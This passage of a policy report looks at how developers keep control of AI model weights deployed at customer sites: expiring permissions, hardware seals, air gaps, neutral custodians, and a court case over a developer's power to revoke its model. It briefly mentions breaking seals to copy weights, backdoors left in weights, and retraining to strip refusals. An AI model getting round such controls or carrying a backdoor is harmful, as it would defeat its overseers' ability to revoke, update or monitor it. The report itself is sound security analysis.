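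Breaking a hardware seal takes more skill than breaking TaylorMLP, and the attacker risks being caught in the building. But either break gives the attacker a copy of the weights, as an ordinary leak would, and expiring permissions do not affect a copy that someone has already decrypted.

### Who controls the model on site

Expiring permissions let a developer shut down a model in a building it does not own, as long as nobody has broken the seal. Suppose each permission lasts 24 hours and the server requests a new one only when the old one runs out. If the developer decides at a random moment to stop granting renewals, the model keeps running for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. A shorter period lets the developer stop the model sooner, but then a brief network failure can also stop an honest customer's model.

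Developers have good reasons to want this control. They may need to block a way around the model's refusals, obey a government order like the one that stopped Fable 5 in June, or cut off a customer that breaks its agreement. A customer that still depends on its supplier may see the same control as a threat, and updates add to the worry. AWS can repair flaws in Nitro's firmware by changing it while the machines are running, but this also makes customers depend on whatever AWS installs next.

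This fear was at issue in a court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier it considers a danger to its systems. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

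The ruling is contested. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. If the majority's reasoning stands, a developer's power to update and revoke, which it would present as a safety feature, can count against it when it sells to the military. The Pentagon might consider a supplier safer if it has no way to intervene, even though people worried about a leak might consider that supplier more dangerous.

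An air gap weakens the developer's control and strengthens the customer's. How far it does so depends on whether the permission expires.

| | Connected machine | Air-gapped, permission expires | Air-gapped, no expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | The vendor can send them at any time | Someone carries them in, and the customer can refuse | Someone carries them in, and the customer can refuse |
| Revocation | Takes effect at the next renewal | Takes effect when the current permission ends | Only if the customer cooperates |
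| Monitoring | Automated reports can leave the building | Only through records that someone carries out | Only through records that someone carries out |
| Main risk to the customer | Sudden changes or loss of service | Loss of service if no new permission arrives | Flaws stay unrepaired |

A courier cannot bring a new permission every day, so an isolated machine needs permissions that last longer. If each lasts 90 days, a model that the developer wants to withdraw keeps running for 45 days on average. A military customer might reject even a 90-day permission, since the developer could refuse to renew it in the middle of a war.

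An air gap also does not undo choices the developer made before delivery. Trained refusals remain in the weights, as would any backdoor. A customer with its own copy could retrain the model to remove the refusals, but the seal prevents this. A ministry that wants a model free of the developer's influence therefore has reason to object to the seal as well as to the network connection.

The parties can divide control. They can agree to keep the model at one version until the customer has tested the next, which protects the customer from surprises but leaves known flaws unfixed for longer. The Weight Custody Manifest needs the signatures of both the builder and the custodian, so if the custodian is independent, the developer cannot change the approved software alone. Most developers would be unwilling to let the customer run the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever runs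 a key service protected only by software rules can decrypt the weights once they have the encrypted file. A neutral custodian could keep renewing permissions on agreed terms, somewhat like an escrow agent, but both sides would have to trust it in a crisis.

A developer can also rely on people, as OpenAI does at Los Alamos. The laboratory runs o3 where OpenAI cannot reach it, but it has armed guards and staff with security clearances, and OpenAI knew this when it chose the laboratory. Few banks or ministries can offer the same, so the developer has to trust their hardware more, even though it is easiest to attack when nobody from outside can watch it.
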